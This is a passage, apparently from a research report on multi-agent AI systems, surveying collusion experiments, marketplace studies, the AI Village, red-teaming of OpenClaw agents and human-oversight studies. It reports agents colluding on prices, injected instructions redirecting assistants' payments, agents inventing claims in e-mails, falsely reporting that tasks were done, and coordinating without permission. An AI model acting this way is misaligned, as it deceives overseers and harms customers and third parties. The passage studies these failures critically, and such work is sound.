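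The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, which is reasonable for a software project but could be most of the time available before a flood.

Agents can also agree a truce without consulting their principals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to find the fastest version of the program. The agent converting it to Rust looked for speed measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat, so two principals lost a contest they had never agreed to. If the traffic agent and the public-messaging agent settled the future of Mill Bridge in this way, neither the roads authority nor the duty officer would have made the decision. In many of the better endings, the agents apologised in written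 notes, removed their harmful code and, sensibly, asked a person to step in, since only the people who gave the instructions could decide which language they wanted.

Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the set-up was extreme because the agents had completely incompatible instructions and discovered one another only through the damage they caused. A useful follow-up would test how much of the conflict a single sentence about the other agents would prevent. The three agents were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to reach a truce. Agents from three different companies might not interpret an apology or a proposed contest in the same way.

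### Matching prices and crowded queues

The agents in the migration experiment harmed one another's principals, but agents that cooperate with each other can also harm everyone else. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 for an item, charge 15, and share 100 customers equally. Each makes a profit of 25 × 5 = 125. A seller that cuts its price to 14.90 gets all 100 customers and makes 490. The others then have a reason to go even lower, and in a single round of the game the price should fall to around 10.

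In Anthropic's games, three to eight seller agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices exactly by using the public list of offers.

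The agreement in the private channel is clear evidence of collusion. The price matching without that channel is weaker evidence, because honest competitors with the same costs would also end up charging the same price. The size of the markup would help distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report it. If the matched prices were well above cost, banning private messages between sellers' agents would do little for customers, and a regulator would have to monitor prices.

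Similar agents don't always cooperate so well. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Something similar happened in the job-queue experiment described earlier, where the system accepted only about one request in 20,500. Most of the requests were probably repeats for the same jobs, so this probably doesn't mean that millions of jobs went undone. But repeating a request follows the same logic as choosing the river road, because each extra request slightly improves one agent's chances and makes the queue worse for everyone.

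Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, and says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on the model. For a shelter booking service, numbered tickets might be simpler, because a family's assistant with a guaranteed place in the queue gains nothing by asking again.

### A simulated market

Markets are a natural use for agents that serve different people, because buyers and sellers expect to have different interests. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistants acting for customers search for a business, ask it questions and pay, while agents acting for the businesses answer and make offers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

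A customer wants certain items and certain features, such as tacos and parking. The customer's gain is

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, the customer values it at $40. Buying it for $18 from a restaurant with parking brings a gain of $22, while buying it for $18 from one without parking brings a loss of $18.

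When the assistants had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models produced larger total gains than two simple rules. One rule picked any restaurant with the right dishes and the other picked the cheapest of these, both without regard to features like parking. When the researchers gave the assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The assistants were therefore good at questioning businesses and comparing offers once they had good matches to choose from. The study compared the assistants with rules instead of with people using an ordinary website, so its results don't measure how much a real customer would gain.

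When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made its drop larger. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its results didn't improve either.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists do harm partly because the assistants tend to accept the first offer they receive. In a test with three businesses, the assistants chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first across all models, but its own figures for GPT-4.1 with contractors are 60% and 13%, a factor of only 4.5.

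Even the smaller factor would matter in a real market, because a business could gain more from a faster agent than from better food. However, the three businesses in this test appear to have been identical, so taking the first offer probably didn't harm the customer. The assistants would have had to compare the offers to detect this, but a test with a better second offer would measure the harm more directly. The contract net deals with this problem by setting a fixed deadline for bids, so that the agent that announced the task can compare them all.

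The market was also static, with no business reputations or repeat customers. With repeated dealings, assistants might learn to wait for better offers, or businesses might learn to exploit assistants that don't.

### A market with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once but carried out the deals from only one.

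In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But no comparison group of employees traded for themselves, so it isn't clear how many of these deals people would have made anyway. Nobody could veto a purchase, and one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

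The other markets tested whether a better agent gets better deals. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, less capable model. Participants with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

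People with the worse agent didn't seem to notice. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is understandable, since a seller who receives $38 for a broken bicycle can't see that another agent would have got $65.

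The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model the agents used. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard received about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions for sellers or buyers. The 69 participants were too few to rule out a small benefit.

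A price difference only moves money from one participant to another. There is no clear sign that better agents also found trades that weaker ones missed, which could have benefited everyone. Of the 782 deals in the four markets, 186 came from the market whose deals Anthropic carried out, where everyone had Opus. The other three markets averaged about 199.

The participants were also volunteers who worked together at an AI company and were spending money it had given them, so they had little reason to cheat one another. Strangers with more at stake might cheat, and firms could design their agents to exploit weaker ones.

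### When one agent is faulty

In all the failures described so far, the agents pursued goals their principals could openly admit to. Chugh and colleagues also ran their meetings with one faulty agent, which could be malicious, badly configured or incompetent.

Stalling was the easiest way to do damage. The faulty agent replied promptly and politely but always gave a reason why its principal couldn't come. With a shared session and Opus as the professor's agent, honest groups of three to seven assistants arranged their meeting in 80% to 100% of runs. With one stalling agent, the rate fell to 40%. The effect was less consistent for GPT-5.4, whose success rate with five assistants was 50% with or without the stalling agent.

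Stalling worked because nobody had specified how many assistants had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. Without such a rule, the professor's agent had no good way to tell a saboteur from someone with a full calendar. A rule would also help honest groups, which can otherwise wait indefinitely for one person.

False information worked better against some models than others. A faulty agent told another agent that one of its appointments had been cancelled, which would free the time for a new meeting. This worked every time when all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, but in only 20% to 30% of runs when the professor's agent ran on Opus. In one run where it failed, the professor's agent asked for proof and offered another time. Threats succeeded less often, in 10% to 30% of runs.

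The models' safety training gave limited protection. The models refused direct requests to deceive another agent, but they passed on falsehoods that a principal stated as fact. For example, the roads authority could wrongly tell the storm city's traffic agent that Mill Bridge is open. The agent would be honest in repeating this, so no test of its honesty would reveal the error.

Bansal and colleagues also made some businesses in the simulated market cheat, giving them descriptions with invented awards, false reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to the customers' assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. The descriptions were fixed in advance, whereas a dishonest business in a real market would keep rewriting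 its description until it worked.

The researchers chose the attacks, so the results measure how often an attack succeeds but not how often anyone would attempt it. A city needs both figures to estimate its risk, and it can get the rate of attempts only from records of agents in real use.

The right remedy still depends on whether an agent is lying or failing honestly. A stopping rule would end an acknowledgement loop, and a shared session can prevent a split booking, but neither would stop an agent that lies. Chugh and colleagues propose separate layers of safeguards partly for this reason. Some remedies for honest failures may also help an attacker. The Opus agent arranged staff meetings well when a shared session let it collect everyone's availability in one place, but the session also led it to send students updates about meetings that didn't involve them. In another test, several agents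 each asked about a different day so that one of them could piece together the professor's whole week. In every run, the professor's agent gave out availability and named the events on the calendar.

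## What has been observed when agents run in the open

Outside the laboratory, agents also have to deal with real customers, strangers and accidents. The oldest useful records involve programs far simpler than language models, so it is easier to work out what went wrong.

### Two booksellers and a textbook

In April 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory in Berkeley tried to buy the textbook *The Making of a Fly* on Amazon. Used copies started at about $35, but the only two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen followed the prices for several days and described them in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

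He found that the first seller reset its price once a day to 0.9983 times the second seller's price, just low enough to be the cheaper of the two. A few hours later, the second seller reset its own price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. One full round therefore multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and after n rounds

price = starting price × 1.268ⁿ

At one round a day, the price doubles about every three days, and the price of a $40 book passes $23 million in eight weeks. The price rises without limit as long as the product of the two multipliers is greater than one. If the second seller had used 0.99, the product would have been about 0.988, and both prices would have fallen towards zero.

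The higher price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day the first seller's price was down to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. Eisen could predict each new price from the last one, so the multipliers are well established. The reason for the second seller's markup is less certain. Eisen guessed that this seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in.

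Two cautious agents could produce the same loop in the storm city. Suppose a transport agent orders 20% more bus seats than there are shelter beds, and a shelter agent requests 10% more beds than there are bus seats. Each margin is sensible by itself, but together they increase the number of beds by 32% each round. Starting from 100 beds, five rounds produce about 400, even though the number of evacuees hasn't changed.

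### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes were already down about 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Their account begins with futures contracts that track an index of 500 large companies.

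| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An investment fund starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, buy some of them |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | These traders start selling as well, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
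| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds, and the price begins to recover |

The fund's program was set to target sales of 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 9,000. If the traders' exchanges doubled the volume, the target would rise to 18,000, even with no new buyers.

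The trouble spread to individual shares. Many automated trading systems paused because prices were moving so fast, which left very few genuine offers to buy or sell. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The regulators had records of every order, but their account of the causes was incomplete. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulating the same futures market, and said his orders had contributed to the crash. The 2010 report doesn't mention him. The value of the five-second pause is less disputed. The pause gave buyers time to return, and nobody had to identify the cause for it to work.

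### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026, and *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.6 million agents registered in the site's first weeks. Posts about machine consciousness and new religions soon drew press attention.

The number of registrations is a poor measure of the number of separate participants. In early February, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. The site also could not check whether a post came from an agent or from a person using a script.

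*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to measure how much people steered the agents. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that can wake an agent at fixed intervals, every 30 minutes by default. An agent running without prompting should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any time. The study divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. The result is 0 for gaps of 30, 30 and 30 minutes, and about 1.3 for gaps of 2, 3 and 85 minutes, which have the same average. The higher value suggests that somebody was prompting the agent.

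By this measure, none of the six most famous episodes on the site started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments. This is good evidence against the more sensational press reports, but timing is an imperfect guide to autonomy. An owner can write one instruction that the agent follows on schedule for weeks. Irregular posts can come from faulty software, and Shapira and colleagues found that before a February update, OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run.

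A second study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), looks for signs that Moltbook's agents influenced or learned from one another. The site's average content soon stabilised, although individual agents kept writing about different things. Agents hardly adjusted their posts to match those of agents they interacted with. Some became influential for a while, but none gained a lasting following. The study attributes this partly to the lack of shared memory.

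This result is compatible with the controlled experiments in which agents gave up correct answers to agree with a group. Those agents had to answer the same question, usually within a few rounds, whereas an agent on Moltbook can read a handful of posts, write one and retain almost nothing for its next visit. Having many agents talk to one another is therefore not enough to produce a society that learns.

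*Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which a human instruction led to what looked like spontaneous social behaviour among agents. A researcher had told an agent a password and then pressed it to delete the message. The agent's owner later asked it to write a post about the previous day, which it published on Moltbook. Another agent then added the first to a public list of "arrests" for stealing the password, although the researcher had shared the password herself and approved the deletion. An outsider who saw only the list might have concluded that agents had begun to police one another.

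### The AI Village

In the AI Village, outsiders can follow the agents' work from goal to result. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, gives each agent there a computer, internet access, an e-mail account and a place in a group chat. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts.

The Village has grown quickly. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky) gives the figures for its first nine months. Kozobarich (2026) followed its work as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

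| Period | Agents | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| October to December 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 |
| Kozobarich's account, 2026 | 27 | 8 |

If the Village still runs only on weekdays, this is an increase from 40 agent-hours a week to 1,080.

The staff post a goal, usually a new one each week, and the agents organise the work through the chat. Some goals, such as holding an event, need a joint effort. For others, each agent works on its own project or competes with the rest. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the staff later split the chat into two rooms, one for the best model from each leading developer and one for the others, so that weaker agents would not distract stronger ones.

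Agents sometimes made up for one another's weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it asks other agents to do jobs that require looking at a screen. When Grok 4 spent days failing to build a personal website, Claude 3.7 Sonnet built and published one for it. The Grok story comes from AI Digest's timeline, which carries a warning that a language model wrote its summaries and may have made mistakes.

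The chat also spread errors. While the agents were planning an event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. The other agents accepted this, and the group lost more than eight hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly reported that its software was broken when it was mostly clicking in the wrong place, and other agents then began to doubt their own computers. Sharing information helped, however, in a contest to complete as many games as possible. Agents announced which games they were winning, and those that copied these choices scored more than they would have alone.

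The organisers also gave some of the goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole Village. They ran only a few such trials, but the result agrees with the controlled comparisons in which a team often brought no advantage.

#### Memory as a hand-off

An agent in the Village also has to pass information to itself between sessions. After about 40 actions, it writes down what it wants to keep, then starts a new session with only those notes and recent messages. When the notes get too long, the agent shortens them. Kozobarich found that this process tended to preserve conclusions but lose the doubts and reasons behind them. For example, an agent can keep the note "I checked the document thoroughly" but drop the detail that it checked only half of it.

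The weather agent's 60% could be lost in the same way even if no other agent handled the message. If its notes say only "flood expected at Mill Bridge", it will start its next session more certain of the flood than its forecast justified.

Keeping more records did not solve the problem. The agents wrote onboarding guides but did not direct new agents to them, and they rediscovered lessons already in their own documents. They could search the Village's history but often did not. For the storm city, this means a shared store is useful only if the harness shows an agent the relevant entry when it is needed.

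#### Where people had to help

During the first months, any viewer could write in the chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, and occasionally misled them for fun. With this help, four agents raised $1,984 for charity in 38 days, and a later group held an event in a San Francisco park that drew 23 guests, short of the 100 they had aimed for.

After the organisers closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025, the agents sold their own merchandise and one of them gained 98 subscribers to a blog in a week, all with little help. But for an experiment on human volunteers, they recruited only 39 of the 126 people they needed, and then discovered that they had never set up the conditions they meant to compare. The staff had already intervened to stop them from misleading the volunteers about payment and ethical approval.

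The worst problem was contact with strangers. Claude agents tried to send about 300 e-mails promoting a benefits calculator and a game, and most of the e-mails contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had also made up many of the addresses. Agents now need staff approval before they contact anyone who hasn't written to them first, and the staff approve a message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Otherwise the staff rarely intervene, sending one to four steering messages in a typical 20-hour week.

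Newer models needed less help. Claude Opus 4.5 finished 15 chess matches in a tournament, compared with 8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Tekofsky reports that agents from late 2025 were more truthful and stayed on task longer. This trend is probably real, but the Village runs only one copy of each model, and each copy keeps its own notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded its misclicks as software faults and so expected more faults the next day. A fresh copy without those notes might have behaved differently.

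### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues deliberately looked for problems, whereas the Village's organisers mostly wait for them to appear. In February 2026 they set up six agents on OpenClaw, each with its own computer, e-mail account, files, memory and access to group chats. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes to try to make them fail.

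The agents often disclosed information to people who had no right to it. One gave a researcher a list of 124 e-mails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a social security number but later disclosed it in the text of an e-mail, together with bank and medical details. It apparently treated the number as private only when someone asked for it specifically.

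Some agents also reported success when they had failed. The agent with the password said that it had deleted the secret, but it had only disabled its own e-mail software, which the owner then had to reinstall. The message was still in the online mailbox. Another time, the same agent announced more than a dozen times that it had stopped responding, but answered the next person who wrote. False reports are especially dangerous in an ecosystem. If the traffic agent wrongly reports that it has closed Mill Bridge, cars will continue to cross while the messaging agent directs drivers elsewhere and the duty officer turns to another problem.

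Other failures involved no deception. One owner told an agent to check its e-mail and reply where appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. An agent asked to monitor a file started two programs that would run forever, reported that the job was done and moved on.

#### The nine-day exchange

In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a new question. The exchange lasted about one hour, after which the agents cancelled the scheduled tasks that had been prompting them to reply. The preprint released on 23 February had reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. This was the study's best-known result, but a later version corrected the duration.

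The corrected version is less alarming but still shows a problem. During that hour the agents designed a coordination procedure that nobody had requested, and Flux set up a further task to check for new messages indefinitely. But the agents also stopped without human help, which the nine-day version had suggested they couldn't.

A misunderstanding had led to the test. A person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Their owner had full access to the system, but saw the agents replying to each other, assumed they were in an endless loop, and shut Flux down.

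#### Agents that helped one another

Two of the Claude agents, Doug and Mira, cooperated well. Doug had learned to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's computer had no browser and the website blocked the download. Mira tested each step and reported exactly what had gone wrong. Largely because of this report, Doug was able to suggest another address, which worked, and explain how to install a browser for later tasks.

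The two agents also shared a warning without being asked. A researcher had separately asked each to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug pointed out that the same person had made a series of similar requests to both. Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. But the researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira's next session might have started without it.

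Agreement between the two agents could also create false confidence. In another test, both correctly rejected a message claiming that an impostor controlled their owner's accounts, and each treated the other's conclusion as support. But both had checked the claim by asking one of those accounts, and an impostor would have given them the same reassuring answer.

The results show that these failures can occur in working systems, but the conditions were unusually permissive. The agents had few restrictions on their tools, and OpenClaw's own security advice warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked their owners what to do next even when told to act independently. A careful organisation would probably have fewer disclosures, but better access controls would not prevent an agent from making false reports,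 such as saying a bridge is closed when it is open.

### AI accounts among people

On a social network for people, one operator may run a campaign through many accounts that appear unrelated. Researchers have measured some of what AI adds to such campaigns but have much less evidence about agents that coordinate with one another.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia that began using language models to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the old ones. The increase came from people using AI as a writing tool, not from a group of agents planning a campaign.

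Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that agents could maintain separate identities for months, adapt to each community and coordinate their posts to give a false impression of public agreement. Experimental evidence makes each of these abilities plausible, but the article is mainly an argument about what could happen rather than a count of observed cases.

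Accounts that use AI are hard to count because researchers tend to find the ones with careless operators. In an earlier study, Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to promote suspicious websites. They searched for posts that accidentally included the model's standard refusals, such as a sentence beginning "as an AI language model". This search would have missed an operator who deleted those posts.

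Researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum for months, posting more than 1,700 comments without telling the other members. The moderators learned of the accounts only when the researchers told them in 2025. The case shows that a busy forum can fail to detect AI accounts, but it isn't evidence that such accounts are common.

The storm city's social media agent would face the same difficulty. If 200 accounts post that Mill Bridge is clear, they could belong to 200 drivers or to one operator. The record of earlier relays would not help the agent tell which, because each account would present its post as an original observation. A traffic camera picture could show whether the bridge is clear without anyone having to identify the accounts.

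### Rates, causes and unreported cases

None of these records gives a reliable failure rate. Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception, and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. That is 0.06% of the summaries, but it doesn't measure how often agents deceive people, because many of the summaries must cover routine steps with no opportunity to deceive. The search also excluded false claims without a stated intention, such as o3's habit of inserting invented data and later treating it as real. Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate rates, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried one kind of deception that failed before finding another that worked, so a success rate calculated from the published cases would be far too high.

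Causes are difficult to establish because several conditions usually change at once. The Village's newer agents had better models, but they also worked longer hours, alongside different agents and under revised instructions. Researchers also cannot rerun a goal with the same internet and the same people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately during a security test coordinated without permission. Anderson cautioned the following month that many details were still unclear, including how much safety training the models had received.

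Unreported cases could make failures seem rarer or more common than they are, because nobody reports the failures that go unnoticed or the thousands of ordinary hand-offs that go well. Even the Village's organisers say that they can examine only a fraction of what their agents produce, and they have released more than a year of transcripts for other researchers to study. The storm city would need similar records. If its log held only complaints, the duty officer could not tell whether three lost warnings meant three failures in 30 messages or three in 30,000.

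## Studies of people who work with and supervise agents

Researchers could use the storm city's logs to measure how often messages between agents go missing, but they have to study people to learn how well the duty officer uses the messages that arrive. The right study depends on the person's job.

### The positions people can hold

| Position | What the person does | In the storm city |
|---|---|---|
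| Principal | Sets an agent's goal and permissions | Managers at the weather service, the roads authority, the social media firm and the city |
| Approver | Allows or blocks each action before it happens | The duty officer, for phone alerts |
| Supervisor | Watches and can intervene | A traffic controller who can overrule the traffic agent |
| Source of information | Supplies facts, perhaps unknowingly | A resident who posts a picture of the underpass |
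| Recipient | Decides what to do about a warning | Anyone whose phone receives the alert |
| Third party | Bears the effects without having chosen an agent | A lorry driver stuck at a closed bridge |

An approver is often called a human in the loop, and a supervisor is often called a human on the loop. One person can hold several positions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that even the user of a single agent has to at once pursue a goal, grant permissions, check the results and foresee what might go wrong.

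The law limits who can hold some positions. In the United States, federal law makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for issuing storm warnings, which the National Weather Service, part of the Commerce Department, does in practice. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) explain in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that the Weather Service's local offices issue each tornado warning, which broadcasters, sirens and text messages then pass on. An American city's messaging agent could relay a tornado warning, but it couldn't issue the official one.

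### How many requests one person can handle

Suppose the city adds agents until it has 30, and each sends the duty officer eight approval requests an hour. The officer then receives 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds. An officer who needs 40 seconds for each can answer only 90 in the first hour, which leaves 150 waiting. Requests also come in bursts, because a sudden rise in the river prompts every agent to send one. If all 30 agents send a request at once and the officer spends 15 seconds on each, the last agent waits seven and a half minutes.

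Most people who run several agents today have far fewer than 30. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), using data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that 28.6% of one group at OpenAI had at some point managed five or more agents at once. When Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers for *ParallelPilot*, the most common number of agents was three. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of agents that one expert can reliably oversee as an open question.

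*OrchVis* (2025) proposes putting an orchestrator between the person and the other agents, because the effort of directing agents one by one grows at least in proportion to their number. The person would read one summary instead of, say, 30 reports, but might miss the details needed to spot a mistake.

### Three ways to use an officer's time

The officer could approve everything, approve only the serious actions, or let the agents act and review the log afterwards. If only 12 of the 240 hourly requests are serious, approving only those gives the officer five minutes for each. The AI Village's staff do something similar when they approve e-mails to strangers. Reviewing the log afterwards is reasonable for changes to traffic-light timing, which the officer can reverse, but not for an alert to 14,000 phones, which nobody can recall.

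Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of giving an agent permission to act. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

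| | Approve everything | Model refers some actions | Participant's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests to the participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so a person had approved every one that went ahead.

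An unrequested action isn't always harmful. Many users would welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and between 84% and 100% of participants in each group approved one. Even excluding that call, participants who approved everything let through about a third of the unrequested actions. The comparison between groups is less certain, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, and that group's difference from the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

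Approval by stakes requires reliably identifying the serious requests. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, and it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. The test deliberately included difficult cases, but at that rate one or two of the city's 12 serious requests an hour would bypass the officer.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that screening by risk is the only method claimed to combine high security with little fatigue, and that no product yet uses it. Whether any product does may depend on the definition, because some coding tools already have a model review each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that requests for permission show whether the action can be undone. This would help the duty officer decide which requests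 to spend the full five minutes on.

The evidence on reviewing agents' work afterwards comes mostly from programming. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, who could often skip live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that were easy to check later. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and the finding may not apply to a flood response, which is neither small nor easy to check.

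### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly on AI older than today's language models. On average, people working with AI did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

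A person and an AI working together can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose the duty officer judges 70% of flood reports correctly, an agent judges 90% correctly, and the two together judge 80% correctly.

A successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found and read the papers, yielding 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But the combination again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

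The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage, so the agents may have misread some of the others. Still, the pattern is fairly convincing because it appeared in two largely separate sets of experiments.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, but it suggests that the officer should check things the agents can't, for example by phoning the dam's operator, instead of repeating their calculations. The averages also don't show how well one person can oversee 30 agents, because an experiment could qualify with just one person and one AI system working on a task together.

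### Supervising several agents at once

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest experiment on supervision, which involved 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in August 2024. Of these, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise an AI agent that handled simple chats while they handled harder ones themselves. The other workers handled all their chats themselves. Workers typically had about three chats open at once.

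The agent shortened simple chats by an average of 16.8%, but customers' ratings of them fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. In the harder chats, ratings rose by 0.09, apparently because workers could give those chats more attention. Across all chats, service was 3.2% faster with no clear change in quality. The simple chats made up only about 6% of the total, so the drop in their ratings hardly affected the average.

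Wang and colleagues then matched the chats that the agent had started with similar chats handled entirely by people.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customer came back within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected an unhappy customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
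| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers' interventions helped in chats with technical problems but were less successful once a customer was angry. Workers also replied more slowly and wrote less to angry customers. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should step in early. This is plausible, but the matching can't fully support it, because angry customers might have rated a person poorly too. The experiment randomly assigned workers to supervise the agent, but the timing of their interventions wasn't random.

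The result is a reason for the storm city to bring the officer in when a forecast first becomes doubtful, before residents receive contradictory messages. The officer would then be interrupted more often, sometimes unnecessarily.

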